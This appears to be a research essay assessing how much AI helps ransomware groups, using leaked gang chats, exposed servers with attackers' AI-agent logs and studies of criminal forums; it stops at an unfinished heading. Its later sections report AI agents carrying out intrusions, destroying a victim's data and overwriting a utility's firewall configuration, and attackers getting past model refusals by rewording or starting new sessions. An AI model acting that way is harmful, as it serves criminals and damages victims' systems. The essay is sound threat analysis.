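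Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources available. By 2023 these resources included free ransomware, Conti's manual in Russian and English, and logins to company networks for a few thousand dollars. A study that compares people using AI with people who have none of these resources will overstate the uplift. An AI system that can only explain what is in Conti's 37 files adds little for a patient reader, although the reader can ask it follow-up questions.

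The original LockBit programme gives the best indication of how much such resources helped people before AI was much help. Up to 114 of its 194 affiliates (59%) had paid thousands to join and appear never to have earned anything, despite having professional ransomware and a name that frightened victims. Of these, 46 never created an attack. They may have lacked skill or access, or lost interest. Another 29 created attacks but never negotiated, perhaps because they could not complete a break-in or the victim ignored the ransom note. The other 39 negotiated but still got nothing, possibly because they bargained poorly or their victims had good backups.

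The programme attracted experienced criminals, so the other 41% doesn't measure how often a typical beginner succeeds. The $777 programme probably had more beginners, but attackers were already using chatbots by then. Neither record shows who had attacked a company before joining, so a true beginner's baseline success rate is unknown. It is probably well below 41%, even with the software, the manual and a purchased login. An AI system would have to raise that rate to provide meaningful uplift.

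## Where operators failed

LockBit's records show how far each affiliate got, but not what stopped the ones who earned nothing. The chats from Conti, Black Basta and The Gentlemen sometimes show why operators failed, because members complained to one another when something went wrong.

The operators' failures had five main causes. Execution failed when the technical work broke down. Judgement failed when the group chose a victim it should have left alone or made a claim it could not support. Concealment failed when outsiders could trace members or get into their systems. Coordination failed when people went unpaid, worked to exhaustion or lost touch. Trust failed when members cheated their victims or one another. Some cases had more than one cause.

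### Why complaints do not give a failure rate

Members wrote about problems more than about work that went to plan. Conti's chats, for example, leave out most of its income. Gray and colleagues identified $77.9 million in income with the help of other records, but only $3.4 million of that, about 4%, was in ransom payments to addresses mentioned in the chats. Conti dealt with victims mostly through a separate portal, and ransom payments came up in the chats "only incidentally". Set against $31.2 million in expenses, the payments found through the chats alone would suggest that Conti was losing money fast.

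The files from The Gentlemen are similar. Check Point Research describes screenshots of one successful negotiation, in which the group asked for $250,000 and received $190,000. The group claimed hundreds of victims, so it had presumably collected other ransoms too.

Black Basta's members mocked failures, according to Security Affairs, but some failed plans left hardly any trace. Cloudflare's *Black Basta's blunder* reports that the group never used many of the web addresses mentioned in its chats, apparently because the planned operations never took place. A count of complaints would miss such plans and most successes, so it can't give a failure rate.

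### Execution

The clearest stalled intrusion was at the Australian meat producer, where Black Basta's second office had working logins but could not finish the attack. Something similar may have happened to members of The Gentlemen, one of whom wrote in February 2026 that his people were dreaming of getting into networks. In Ransom-ISAC's translation, they had already controlled some machines, but only with an ordinary user's permissions and no way to move further. If they did not know how to continue, they probably lacked tacit skill. But he also said they were improving something, so the problem may have been unfinished software, which a programmer could complete and hand over to them.

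Conti often lost access to machines it had already infected. It controlled them through rented servers and web addresses, and Krebs on Security found that staff pleaded several times a week for money to pay overdue bills. The sums were tiny for a group with Conti's income. In November 2021 an employee asked for $960 to cover two weeks of renewals. In September 2020 the same employee had reported that he had forgotten to pay for one address and that the group had "probably" lost the machines that depended on it.

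He may have been wrong about the cause, because American government hackers had begun cutting Conti off from its infected machines the day before. In any case, paying a bill on time takes no tacit skill. Krebs on Security attributes many of Conti's losses of access to simple oversights, and more skilled attackers would not have prevented them.

Black Basta's trouble with decryption is harder to classify. Some victims reported that they never received a working key, according to ThreatDown's *Black Basta*. The person who leaked the chats alleged that some members had taken ransoms without supplying a working tool, which would be a scam on paying victims. Halit Alptekin of the security firm Prodaft says in Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* that the chats do mention problems with the encryption process. He adds that people in a dispute with the group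 might use such problems to damage its reputation.

If the software was faulty, Black Basta needed more careful programming and testing, which people can learn in ordinary jobs. If members kept the money on purpose, more skill would have made no difference. Either way, later victims have less reason to pay a group that may not restore their files.

### Judgement

Black Basta's attack on Ascension succeeded technically but, as far as researchers can tell, earned the group nothing. The hospital company announced on 8 May 2024 that it had switched to emergency procedures. SecurityWeek reports that the negotiator Tinker then proposed giving Ascension the decryption key free, to keep the attack from becoming political, and demanding a ransom only for the stolen data. He seems to have had about $100 million in mind. He also passed on a doctor's post expressing fear for patients, and warned that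 the authorities would treat the attack as terrorism if anyone died. The group's leader was sure that the FBI would get involved.

By 13 May the group had handed over the key and offered proof that it had deleted the data. Ascension apparently paid no ransom, according to an analysis by BushidoToken reported in SecurityWeek. Members also talked about abandoning the name Black Basta. Yoshikawa and colleagues stress that members kept planning how to collect money after recognising the danger to patients, so fear of the police probably influenced them at least as much as conscience.

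The Cipher Brief's *Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs* quotes a member telling his team never to bring him a hospital again. It treats him as an affiliate, and takes the fact that an affiliate had to impose this rule as a sign of weak central control. But SecurityWeek says the same account is generally thought to belong to one of the group's leaders, in which case the ban came from the leadership.

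Finding out that a company runs hospitals takes no special skill, but predicting how governments will react is harder and closer to what Collins calls collective knowledge. Tinker reasoned from the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, after which, he said, Russia had cracked down hard on ransomware groups. Black Basta had someone with relevant experience, but the chats show him applying it only after the group's own attack.

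Some of Conti's attacks on hospitals were deliberate. In October 2020 one of its managers wrote that there would be panic and put the number of hospitals at 428. According to Krebs on Security, this was the number of American medical facilities with infected computers in the group's network. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security warned the industry two days later. Ransomware hit at least a dozen healthcare organisations that week, which was apparently not much worse than usual. The manager expected the alarm and wanted it, so better judgement of the consequences would not have stopped him. The attack on Ireland's health service the next year did fail commercially, because the service refused to pay the $20 million Conti demanded, according to The Intercept (2022).

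It is less certain that Black Basta attacked Russian banks. Russian-speaking criminals have an informal rule against attacking targets at home, because the state tolerates them only while they follow it. Black Basta's leaker accused the group of breaking this rule. Halcyon's *BlackBasta Ransomware Group's Internal Chat Logs Leaked* also reports that a plan to target Russian banks caused dissent, and that a member linked to Qakbot distanced himself from it. But Intel 471's analysts told *Communications of the ACM* that they could not substantiate any such attacks. Perhaps the group discussed attacking the banks but never did, or Halcyon was relying on the leaker's account.

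The 533 Russian internet addresses in the chats were not necessarily targets. The best evidence that Black Basta risked attacking Russian targets is its October 2023 attack on a South Korean car-parts company. Many of the computers allegedly belonged to the company's office in Russia, and members apparently discussed this and went ahead. They knew the rule against such attacks, so their problem was not a lack of knowledge or skill.

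Conti's staff also often told victims that they held "all their data" when in most cases they had only a fraction, according to a Dark Reading article by someone who negotiates with ransomware groups. The bluff fails only if the victim finds out, and until then it may bring in money that the technical work alone would not have earned. The leak made the bluff less useful because victims' negotiators could now read about it.

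The Gentlemen may have tried something similar. *Nvidia ransom demand* (Naprys, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the group gave the chip maker Nvidia less than ten days to pay but had shown no proof of a break-in. The missing proof doesn't establish that the group was bluffing. Judging what a frightened company will believe is partly a tacit skill, so a more skilled negotiator might well bluff more.

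### Concealment

Gray and colleagues found that wallets mentioned in Conti's chats had sent $4.3 million to Gemini, an American cryptocurrency exchange, and $2.9 million to Binance. Both exchanges check their customers' identities, so investigators could use their records to link a payment to a person. The researchers called this poor operational security and were somewhat surprised by the amounts.

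Some of these payments may not have been mistakes. Most of the addresses in the chats were for salaries, and an employee who believed his job was legal had no reason to hide his wages. Members who knew the work was criminal still had to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Dark Reading reports that this had become difficult and that some travelled from city to city to use different banks.

Learning that an exchange asks for identification takes no practice, so any knowledge the operators lacked was codified rather than tacit. It is also unclear what harm the payments did to Conti. In February 2023 the American and British governments sanctioned seven members of the Trickbot group by name. Those seven also appear in Conti's chats, but Gray and colleagues do not say that exchange records identified them.

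The Gentlemen depended on a hosting company that could not protect them. When the company disclosed a break-in on 2 May 2026, it said its customers' data was safe. Two days later the group's administrator complained that the company had "brazenly lied". SOCRadar's *Inside The Gentlemen Ransomware Leak* (2026) says the company already had a reputation for hosting criminals, which presumably made it an attractive target.

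According to Ransom-ISAC, the administrator also admitted in his statement that the intruder had spent a month trying to extract data from the group's storage, and that the group had mistaken the requests for automated traffic. If this is true, it is one of the few recorded failures that more tacit skill might have prevented, because defenders learn to tell a patient intruder from background noise largely through practice. People who are good at breaking into other people's networks may not have this defensive skill.

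Members were also careless in ways that had little to do with skill. Ransom-ISAC found that they shopped for computer parts, watched videos and listened to music on the machines they used for attacks, which made them easier to trace. But SOCRadar notes that they kept sensitive passwords out of the main chat and did not give affiliates the ransomware's source code. The group was still claiming new victims six months after the leak.

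### Coordination

Conti relied heavily on Trickbot, a network of millions of infected computers, to get into companies. On 22 September 2020, American government hackers took control of it. Krebs on Security attributes the operation to the National Security Agency, and Synack's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground* to US Cyber Command. The government hackers sent the infected computers a command to disconnect from the group's servers and filled the group's database with millions of false records.

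Conti's leaders noticed the sabotage within hours. By the next day, one of them had worked out what the intruder had done and why the network's built-in recovery system would not help. He praised the quality of the work, then wrote of the lost machines, "I don't know how to get them back." He was clearly very skilled technically to understand the sabotage of a complicated system so quickly, but the group still lost the machines to an opponent with far greater resources.

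Conti recovered over several weeks by infecting tens of thousands of new computers. It therefore needed labour and fresh access more than new knowledge, though a less experienced group would probably have taken longer.

Such disruptions also made it harder for members to stay in touch. In January 2021, police seized Emotet, another network that Conti used, and everyone then had to choose a new nickname and password. Many members knew their colleagues only by nickname, so they presumably had to work out again who was who.

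Conti's pay crisis in February 2022 shows a similar weakness. In a message to staff printed by The Intercept, a manager admitted that he had been stalling over salaries, hoping the missing leader would come back, and that the emergency reserve had not covered the last payday. He asked everyone to take two or three months off and to send him a contact address and a short description of their job and projects.

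This request suggests that the remaining managers did not fully know who did what. Some of that information was probably lost when the leader disappeared. In Collins's terms, it was relational tacit knowledge, because someone could have written it down but nobody had, perhaps to avoid creating evidence. More technical skill would not have recovered the information or provided the money for wages.

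The same announcement appears under a different username in a separate leak of about 250,000 messages from the Trickbot group, according to CyberScoop's *A look inside Russian cybercrime syndicate TrickBot reveals an organized, potent adversary*. This makes it more likely to be genuine. But not all work stopped. The Intercept found nearly two dozen new posts of victims' documents on Conti's leak site in the three weeks after the announcement, though some may have come from earlier attacks. Allan Liska of Recorded Future told CyberScoop that the leaks had done a lot to disrupt Conti's ransomware business, but that other parts, including Trickbot, had carried on.

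Poor coordination could also cost Conti money during routine operations. In August 2021 a manager complained to the leader that staff sometimes left victims without an answer for half a day, which made affiliates nervous. He thought the group had every opportunity and just needed to be "more professional", as quoted by Krebs on Security. Conti had staggered working weeks so that somebody could always reply. Exhaustion, which also drove people to leave, may have contributed to the delays, but nobody has linked a particular lost ransom to a tired employee. If exhaustion was the cause, Conti needed more people or shorter hours rather than more tacit skill.

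### Trust and the collapse of Black Basta

Insiders may not have caused all the leaks. The affiliate who published Conti's manual in 2021 was an insider, but Alex Holden of Hold Security told Krebs on Security that the person who leaked Conti's chats was not a former affiliate. Keegan Keplinger of the security company SpyCloud thought Black Basta's leaker was probably an insider or a partner, because the messages were vengeful and showed inside knowledge.

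Black Basta was already declining before its chats leaked. The group last listed a victim on 11 January 2025, a month before the chats appeared, and The Cipher Brief says its attacks had slowed by late 2024. Key members reportedly left for the groups Cactus and Akira, according to Barracuda's *Black Basta's rapid collapse* (2025). Halcyon describes disputes over workload and pay, including an administrator's complaint that others earned more. The leaker accused the leader of putting his own profit ahead of the group's unity.

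These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the leaked messages stop months before the group fell apart. The leaker was hostile to the leader and had reason to make him look responsible. Part of the evidence that people moved to Cactus is that both groups used the same remote-access tool, but someone could have passed it on without changing groups.

If the reports of departures are right, Black Basta's members still knew how to carry out attacks when the group collapsed, but no longer wanted to work together. The leak then made their experience less valuable by revealing their methods to defenders. Jambul Tologonov of the security company Trellix expects researchers to recognise them if they reuse their old methods and tools. To avoid that, they would have to spend money on new ones, and presumably time learning to use them.

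A dispute over money also preceded the launch of The Gentlemen. In July 2025 the group's future administrator, then an affiliate of Qilin, publicly accused it of withholding about $48,000 in commission. SOCRadar notes that somebody had uploaded a sample of The Gentlemen's ransomware to a malware-scanning site five days earlier. So he was already building a rival service when he complained, and the unpaid commission may have been only part of his reason for leaving.

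A little over a year later, one of his affiliates cheated him. In October 2026 the security firm CloudSEK reported that this affiliate had used the group's tools, negotiation channels and ransom note to attack more than two dozen organisations in six countries. *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* (Woollacott, 2026) describes how the affiliate published the stolen data on his own site and kept the proceeds. None of those victims appeared on the group's leak site, according to IntelFusions' *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (2026).

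The group's usual cut was only 10%, so the affiliate betrayed it for a fairly small part of his income. The Gentlemen had also made cheating easy by letting affiliates collect ransoms themselves. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that CloudSEK rated one of this affiliate's attacks well above the usual standard. An affiliate this skilled has less need of a core team, so his skill probably made the betrayal more likely.

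The same man was careless about his own security. CloudSEK discovered the scheme because he had left a server and a list of its files open to anyone on the internet.

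## How ransomware groups used AI, by their own records

Other affiliates have also left servers open. Some of these servers, which were discovered between August and November 2026, held logs of attackers directing AI agents, programs that plan a task, run commands and react to the results. Evidence of earlier use comes from the chats of Black Basta and The Gentlemen, whose members talked about AI but left little record of what it did for them.

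AI can help an attacker by providing a skill they lack, by speeding up work they can already do, or by supplying extra labour. These differ in what happens if the AI stops working. If the attacker can no longer do the task, the AI had provided a missing skill. If they can still do it but need a week instead of three days, it had sped them up. If they work as well as before but have time for three victims instead of ten, it had supplied labour. Only the first kind of help lets in people who were kept out by a lack of skill.

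*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks up to 17 November 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected AI use, and grades the evidence for that use. In 146 cases, AI use is graded as confirmed, on evidence such as recovered prompts. In another 110, a security firm inferred it from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are only suspected, a grade that includes cases based on an attacker's own claim. The grades don't cover whether AI made a difference, which is harder to establish.

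### Black Basta's chatbot

Black Basta's leaked chats end in September 2024, when AI models could write fluent text and short programs but were not yet much use as agents. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank, reports that members discussed using ChatGPT for phishing, for debugging tools that kept their access to victims' machines, and for checking stolen email addresses. It compares these uses to the mundane tasks that software developers and project managers give such systems.

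AI sped up debugging, but the programmer still had to supply the faulty code and check whether the correction worked. Checking addresses takes labour rather than skill. For phishing, ChatGPT may have replaced some skill in writing English, but Black Basta already had people who could deceive English-speaking employees by phone and email. The chats don't show that an email written by ChatGPT ever got the group into a company.

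ChatGPT did not solve the group's shortage of good programmers. In April 2024, the leader was still complaining about the developer of the Qakbot replacement.

### A panel in three days

The administrator of The Gentlemen told colleagues that he had used AI to build the management panel for the group's ransomware in three days. According to Check Point Research, he added that you still need to understand what you are doing and to guide and correct the code. Outsiders can't check his boast about the three days, which may not include later repairs. His caveat is more believable because it makes the achievement less impressive.

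The developer of The Gentlemen's ransomware had also been a Qilin affiliate, and by his own account AI sped up work he already knew. But an experienced attacker is not necessarily a good web programmer, so AI may also have replaced some skill. If so, that skill had never been scarce, since Conti hired ordinary programmers for about $2,000 a month.

AI may have helped The Gentlemen's administrator more by letting him build his panel without hiring a developer, whom he would have had to pay, trust, and show what he was building. The forum user RedLotus had ended up in a dispute with the developer he hired to build a similar panel.

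Analysts have drawn different conclusions from these chats. Check Point's summary for a wider audience says that the group used AI coding assistants to speed up "ransomware development". The full report by its researchers supports this for the panel and for coding help in general, but doesn't show AI writing the program that encrypts files. Ransom-ISAC found no evidence in the chats of AI-made malware or of AI moving through a victim's network. Sophos' profile of the group, *GOLD SHERWOOD* (the security firm's name for it), says the chats reveal potential use of AI, particularly the Chinese model DeepSeek, but that it is unclear exactly how the group used it.

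All these conclusions depend on an incomplete archive. The export that Ransom-ISAC studied is missing the room for tools, where members would probably have discussed AI-written malware.

### Asking the machine instead of a colleague

The administrator also told affiliates to look up technical details, such as how a common make of firewall works internally, with AI instead of asking in the group's channel. A screenshot in the chats shows a model's Russian-language instructions for emailing every user of a widely used office program. KELA describes the group's use of AI as "practical and selective", with members preferring different models for different jobs. They also shared a model with its built-in safeguards removed.

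A colleague who answers questions fills relational gaps in tacit skill, the things a manual's writer left out, and here the administrator wanted AI to answer the questions. If an affiliate could have found the answer in the firewall's documentation, AI only saved them time. It also saved work for the administrator, who seems to have been short of time.

AI did not always help. One affiliate, who broke into networks himself, complained that nothing was working and that the AI was giving him "bullshit advice". He had little reason to invent this, but the complaint doesn't show whether the model was wrong or he had described his problem badly. If he had described it badly, an experienced colleague might have noticed what he had left out.

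If more attackers take their questions to AI, future chat leaks will contain fewer requests for help. Researchers could mistake the drop for a rise in skill unless they also find the AI logs.

### Negotiation and stolen files

In another message the administrator recommended GPT and Claude for dealing with victims, writing that "we're playing negotiator" and that the model would write the text. Ransom-ISAC infers from his casual tone that this was established practice. That is plausible, but the message is a recommendation and doesn't show that any victim received AI-written text.

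A Russian-speaking attacker can use a model to write good English without having that skill. Members also used Reverso, a translation website, so they could get some of this help without a chatbot. Ransom-ISAC expects AI-written text to reduce the group's need for English-speaking callers, but written messages and phone calls serve different purposes. The harder part of negotiation is judging when a frightened company will pay more. None of the quoted messages show the administrator leaving that judgment to a model.

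The best-documented but least important use of AI in the archive is the group's logo. The logo file's metadata lists ChatGPT as the program that made it.

One member made a more ambitious proposal, to rent computing power and have a model search stolen files for important documents and further ways into networks. KELA puts the data at hundreds of gigabytes. He admitted, "I have no idea how to do that", and Check Point Research concludes that the plan stayed theoretical. Ransom-ISAC's timeline lists the computing power as rented in April 2026, but its detailed account describes only a proposal, and the quoted message supports the detailed account.

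The group had good reason to want this. Check Point Research describes how the group stole files from a British software consultancy, found a document about the consultancy's work for a Turkish company, and used it when attacking that company. Nothing suggests that AI found the document. Somebody had to notice it in a large collection, and members may have missed many other useful ones.

RUSI argues that ransomware groups have long lacked the staff, knowledge and English to make full use of what they steal, and expects AI to matter most here. It cites a report by the security firm GuidePoint that another extortion group, FulcrumSec, used a language model to find material it could use against a victim in negotiations. Reading stolen files mainly takes labour, but for attackers with poor English the model also makes up for a skill they lack. RUSI thinks access to victims never limited these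 groups, and notes that Cl0p seemed to struggle with the number of victims after it stole data from more than a thousand organisations at once.

### Agents inside victims' networks

The servers found from August 2026 onwards contain stronger evidence, because a log can record what an attacker told an agent to do and what the agent then did. Biasini (2026) explains in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* that coding assistants leave prompt logs on the user's own machine. However, an agent may report a success that did not happen, so when Sela (2026) reconstructed a card-theft campaign in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, he also relied on the stolen data and checked infected websites.

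The first ransomware case involved a Russian-speaking affiliate of a group called Aurora. The security firm CloudSEK examined his exposed server, whose contents covered April to July 2026, according to *Ransomware Hacker Uses AI to Plan Cyberattacks Against More Than 20 Organizations* (Cyber Security News). *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the attackers used the agent in Cursor, a commercial coding tool. *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Reuters, 2026), based partly on data Reuters reviewed itself, appears to concern the same operation.

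*INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026), published in October by the security firm SOCRadar, describes an operation run by affiliates of two ransomware services, The Gentlemen and INC. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, counts seven exposed servers, with 46 finished copies of ransomware among the files. The 8,257 AI messages came from a single exposed directory, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). They belong to 133 sessions and average 62 messages per session, which suggests long stretches of work rather than single questions.

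The latest case involves an affiliate of the ransomware group Rhysida. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) summarises CloudSEK's study of a server that held his tools, data he had stolen and notes in fluent Russian.

| | Aurora affiliate | INC and The Gentlemen affiliates | Rhysida affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | August 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
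| Work given to the agent | Hands-on work against 10 targets | Carrying out intrusions; tracking victims, passwords and progress | Exploring targets; building tools; keeping records |
| Work the human kept | Supplying a login or an existing way in | Writing instructions for each victim; reviewing every step | Choosing targets; approving sensitive actions |
| Recorded results | Access at 17 of more than 20 organisations; four on the leak site | An estimated 62 organisations targeted; mixed results against security software | Most attempts failed; data stolen from organisations in several countries |
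| Sources | Cyber Security News; The Hacker News | The Hacker News | IntelFusions |

AI agents are now doing the kind of work that Black Basta's second office could not finish. In *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, Markovic (2026) reports that the group behind Aur0ra (apparently another spelling of Aurora) gave agents stolen logins and let them move through victims' networks towards full administrator control. This is the best evidence in these records that AI can do a task for which ransomware groups lacked skilled people.

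The agent may not have replaced a skill its user lacked. The Aurora affiliate had access at 17 organisations but used the agent for hands-on work against only 10 targets. If both counts describe the same set of victims, he got into at least seven without that help. This suggests he could do some of the work himself, though at some of the seven he may have had little more than a purchased login.

An analyst could run a better test with data from the same server by comparing how far the affiliate got with and without the agent, which would hold his skill roughly constant. The comparison would still be unfair if he saved the agent for his hardest targets, or for those where he already had a good login.

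### Persistence and memory

The Rhysida affiliate's results look more like the product of extra labour. He scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw without a confirmed success, built an attack program that never found a real target, and guessed passwords in bulk without getting in. He succeeded with ordinary methods: passwords from earlier leaks, a default password at a forestry company, and an analytics program that its users had not updated. IntelFusions concludes that the AI agent let him keep trying everything at once with less effort.

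SOCRadar's findings on the INC and Gentlemen affiliates are similar. It calls reused passwords their "main force multiplier", and in one case a single password opened several of a victim's systems, including its backups. An agent can try such a password in more places than a tired person would, but the opportunity came from the victim reusing it.

The Rhysida affiliate's notes also show a drawback of working with an agent. Each new session started with no memory of the last, so he kept files for every target listing the task, the known facts and the progress so far, and pasted in a summary of them to resume work. A human attacker would have remembered much of this, but the agent's lack of memory forced the affiliate to turn relational knowledge into codified knowledge. A new partner or the investigators who found the notes could have learned from them how to continue the operation.

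### What the humans decided

SOCRadar calls the operation it found "AI-executed, human-approved". The operator wrote a separate instruction for each victim and reviewed each step, while the agent carried out the intrusion. The Rhysida affiliate chose the targets and told his agent not to test stolen passwords without permission. A failed login can alert a defender, so deciding when to risk one takes judgement about detection that is hard to learn from a manual.

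The attackers may have kept these decisions because agents make them badly, or out of caution. Criminals in other lines of work give agents more freedom, and their attacks can succeed without human approval of every step. The card thief in Sela's account let agents attack online retailers almost unattended and launched 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September 2026, compromising at least 27 companies to some degree.

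A ransomware affiliate has more to lose from an agent's mistakes, however. In one of the card-theft attacks, the agent destroyed the victim's data during its clean-up. That matters little to a card thief, but it is a problem for an attacker who wants to be paid for restoring files.

Another mistake happened at an Australian utility, in a set of intrusions that may have had nothing to do with ransomware. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes how Claude tried to change the utility's firewall settings. When its first attempts failed, it edited and uploaded the whole configuration, after which nobody could reach the firewall. The agent could evidently operate the device but was worse at recognising when to stop. An outage like this alerts the victim that something is wrong.

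Models also refused some requests. The Hacker News reports that the operator in the INC and Gentlemen case reworded refused requests instead of switching to another model. In the case Help Net Security describes, Claude stopped when it recognised a live system that the operator had no confirmed permission to attack, but complied when he tried again in a new session. Biasini and his colleagues at Cisco Talos studied prompt logs from many attackers and found that most could get models to comply without sophisticated techniques. Refusals therefore seem to have delayed these attackers, but getting around them did not take much skill.

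### Experienced users

Some conclusions drawn from the servers are still inferences. CloudSEK has high confidence that the Rhysida affiliate was behind a breach at a Brazilian court, because he had explored its network in October and the group listed it as a victim in November. But the recorded login attempt stopped at a request for a second form of identification. CloudSEK attributes the servers to a Russian speaker because of the language of the notes and the copies of Rhysida's ransomware, but another firm, Hunt.io, had attributed overlapping servers to a Chinese-speaking crew.

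The servers are also a biased sample, since they belonged to people careless enough to leave them open. The sample excludes attackers who use AI but protect their files, and those who tried an agent, had no success and deleted it.

Most of the people in these records seem to have been experienced before they used AI. The Gentlemen's administrator had worked for Qilin. The operator SOCRadar studied also supplied servers and other infrastructure to partners in several ransomware operations, which a beginner probably couldn't do. The Rhysida affiliate had his own software for controlling victims' machines, but this is weaker evidence because his agent helped build tools. Biasini and colleagues found that what attackers achieved with AI depended largely on the skill they already had.

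The records therefore give little evidence of what a beginner could do with the same agents. If the operator in the INC and Gentlemen case approved nearly every step as the agent proposed it, a beginner approving the same steps might have got almost as far. If he regularly stopped the agent from alerting a defender or redirected it to a better approach, the operation still depended on his experience. Counting the approvals, corrections and rejections in the 8,257 messages would help show which happened.

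## Whether AI has helped beginners

Posts on criminal forums, where many beginners gather, and published case reports are more direct evidence about beginners than the attackers' AI logs. Researchers who read what forum members wrote about AI found that AI mainly helps people who already have skills. But AI companies and security firms have published cases in which someone with apparently little skill used AI to do serious damage.

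### The 80% claim

In 2025 a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claimed that 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) write in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* that experienced security professionals quickly debunked the figure. The paper cites the claim as an example of a wider tendency to exaggerate what AI does for criminals.

AI-enabled attacks are hard to count because outsiders can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI. *LLMs & Ransomware*, a December 2025 assessment by the research team at the security firm SentinelOne, says that the evidence comes mainly from AI companies' own reports and, more rarely, from victims who find traces of AI use.

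Any count of AI-enabled attacks also depends on how the term is defined. The Gentlemen made their logo with ChatGPT, so under a loose enough definition all their attacks would be AI-enabled. Even if the 80% figure were sound, we still wouldn't know who was using the AI. If only experienced affiliates were using it, AI would not have increased the number of people able to carry out an attack.

### What forum members wrote about AI

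*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses CrimeBB, a Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* announces the same study, by researchers at Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

The researchers searched the database of 100 million posts for words connected with AI and found 808,526 discussion threads. They dropped those begun before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. From these they took 300 at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across topics. They added 2,603 threads that a language model had classified as about AI-assisted coding or hacking. Two researchers analysed these 3,203 threads, and one of them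 read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The researchers concluded that without the random samples, the threads chosen by the language model would have given a wholly misleading picture of what members did with AI, even though those threads were longer and more obviously relevant. The model also labelled 106 threads as describing somebody who had overcome a barrier with AI's help, but the researchers did not use this count because the model's detailed labels were almost always wrong.

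Beginners showed a lot of interest in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards. They asked for free access and speculated about how such tools would change hacking, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of a beginner succeeding with one. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot. Members who reported success could usually program already, and many were describing their day jobs or hobbies. One member warned that people who don't know how code works can't tell which part has broken, so they can't ask the chatbot to fix it.

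Safeguards were also an obstacle. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and stopped working within days. Biasini found that most attackers got models to comply fairly easily, but that finding came from logs of people actively using AI for attacks, whereas the forums also include people who tried and gave up.

Beginners already had an easier option than AI, because the forums were full of ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill has become marginal to making money from most cybercrime, which depends more on organisation and a workable business. If they are right, AI did little to lower the skill barrier partly because the barrier was already low. This applies less to ransomware, where an affiliate still has to find a way through an unfamiliar company network. The researchers found almost no discussion of AI in ransomware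 operations, so their study is weaker evidence about ransomware than about the small frauds that fill these forums.

The forum study does give a reason to take the silence seriously. When an innovation works, forum members normally start selling tools and services based on it and writing guides. They did this with AI-written spam websites and romance scams, but not with AI agents for running attacks. However, a beginner who had found an agent that could break into companies might keep quiet, and the study covered only forums open to anyone, so it misses closed groups.

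Dupont and colleagues studied some of those closed groups. Their data came from Flare, a firm that monitors criminal forums and employs one of the three researchers. A search returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. They excluded material such as AI pornography, automated cryptocurrency trading and bare lists of tools, and kept 163 threads from 21 forums, some of which admit members only by invitation or after vetting.

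Dupont and colleagues rated the technical level as low in 39.9% of the threads, medium in 28.2% and high in 31.9%. They rated conversations rather than people, so the ratings can't show whether anybody improved. They concluded that criminals were still curious about AI and experimenting with it, with a small core of innovators and many doubters. They also warned that some participants may have been security analysts working undercover.

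Much of the testimony that AI helps only the skilled comes from skilled people, who have a reason to believe it. One forum member argued that good malware still required advanced knowledge, then conceded that he was "probably trying to protect my job". Hughes and colleagues interpret the insistence that only real hackers can use AI well as partly an attempt to preserve the status that technical mastery brings on these forums. The claim may still be true, but many of the members who repeat it share a reason to believe it, so their statements are not independent evidence.

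### Learning from other people

Hughes and colleagues also argue that AI cannot easily replace the way newcomers learn. People join a forum for company and a shared identity as much as for information, and a chatbot provides only the information. Members complained about AI-written posts and said they came to the forum to talk to people. Even in the long threads about Dark AI, members mostly speculated together for fun and got little practical use from the technology.

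This preference for learning from people fits Collins's finding that learners need contact with somebody who already has the skill. It also fits Black Basta, whose leader had to sit down with the people in his second office. But people who post on forums want company. Somebody who learned alone with an AI model would have little reason to join, so the researchers would not see them. A preference for learning from people also doesn't show that learning from a machine fails.

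An AI agent that does the work itself also reduces how much a beginner has to learn. A community also gives beginners the reputation that ransomware services expect of newcomers, and an agent helps less with that.

### Why established groups may not need AI

RUSI bases its scepticism on the history of ransomware. It argues that criminals change their methods when profits fall, not when new technology appears. The ransomware boom of the late 2010s came from new ways of doing business, and many of the technical elements were already nearly a decade old. RUSI therefore expects few groups to rebuild their operations around AI agents while existing methods still pay.

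That is a good reason to expect a group like The Gentlemen to change slowly, but it hardly applies to beginners, who have no profitable method to stick with.

SentinelOne agrees that AI is speeding up ransomware without transforming it, but says that barriers to entry keep falling because people with low to moderate skill can now assemble working tools and even a ransomware service. Its evidence that AI speeds up the work is stronger than its evidence that AI helps beginners. One of the AI-based tools it examined was probably made by a security researcher, and its main example of a real attack comes from Anthropic, which did not report how skilled the attacker was. SentinelOne also warns that people are overinterpreting a small number of cases.

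### Anthropic's cases

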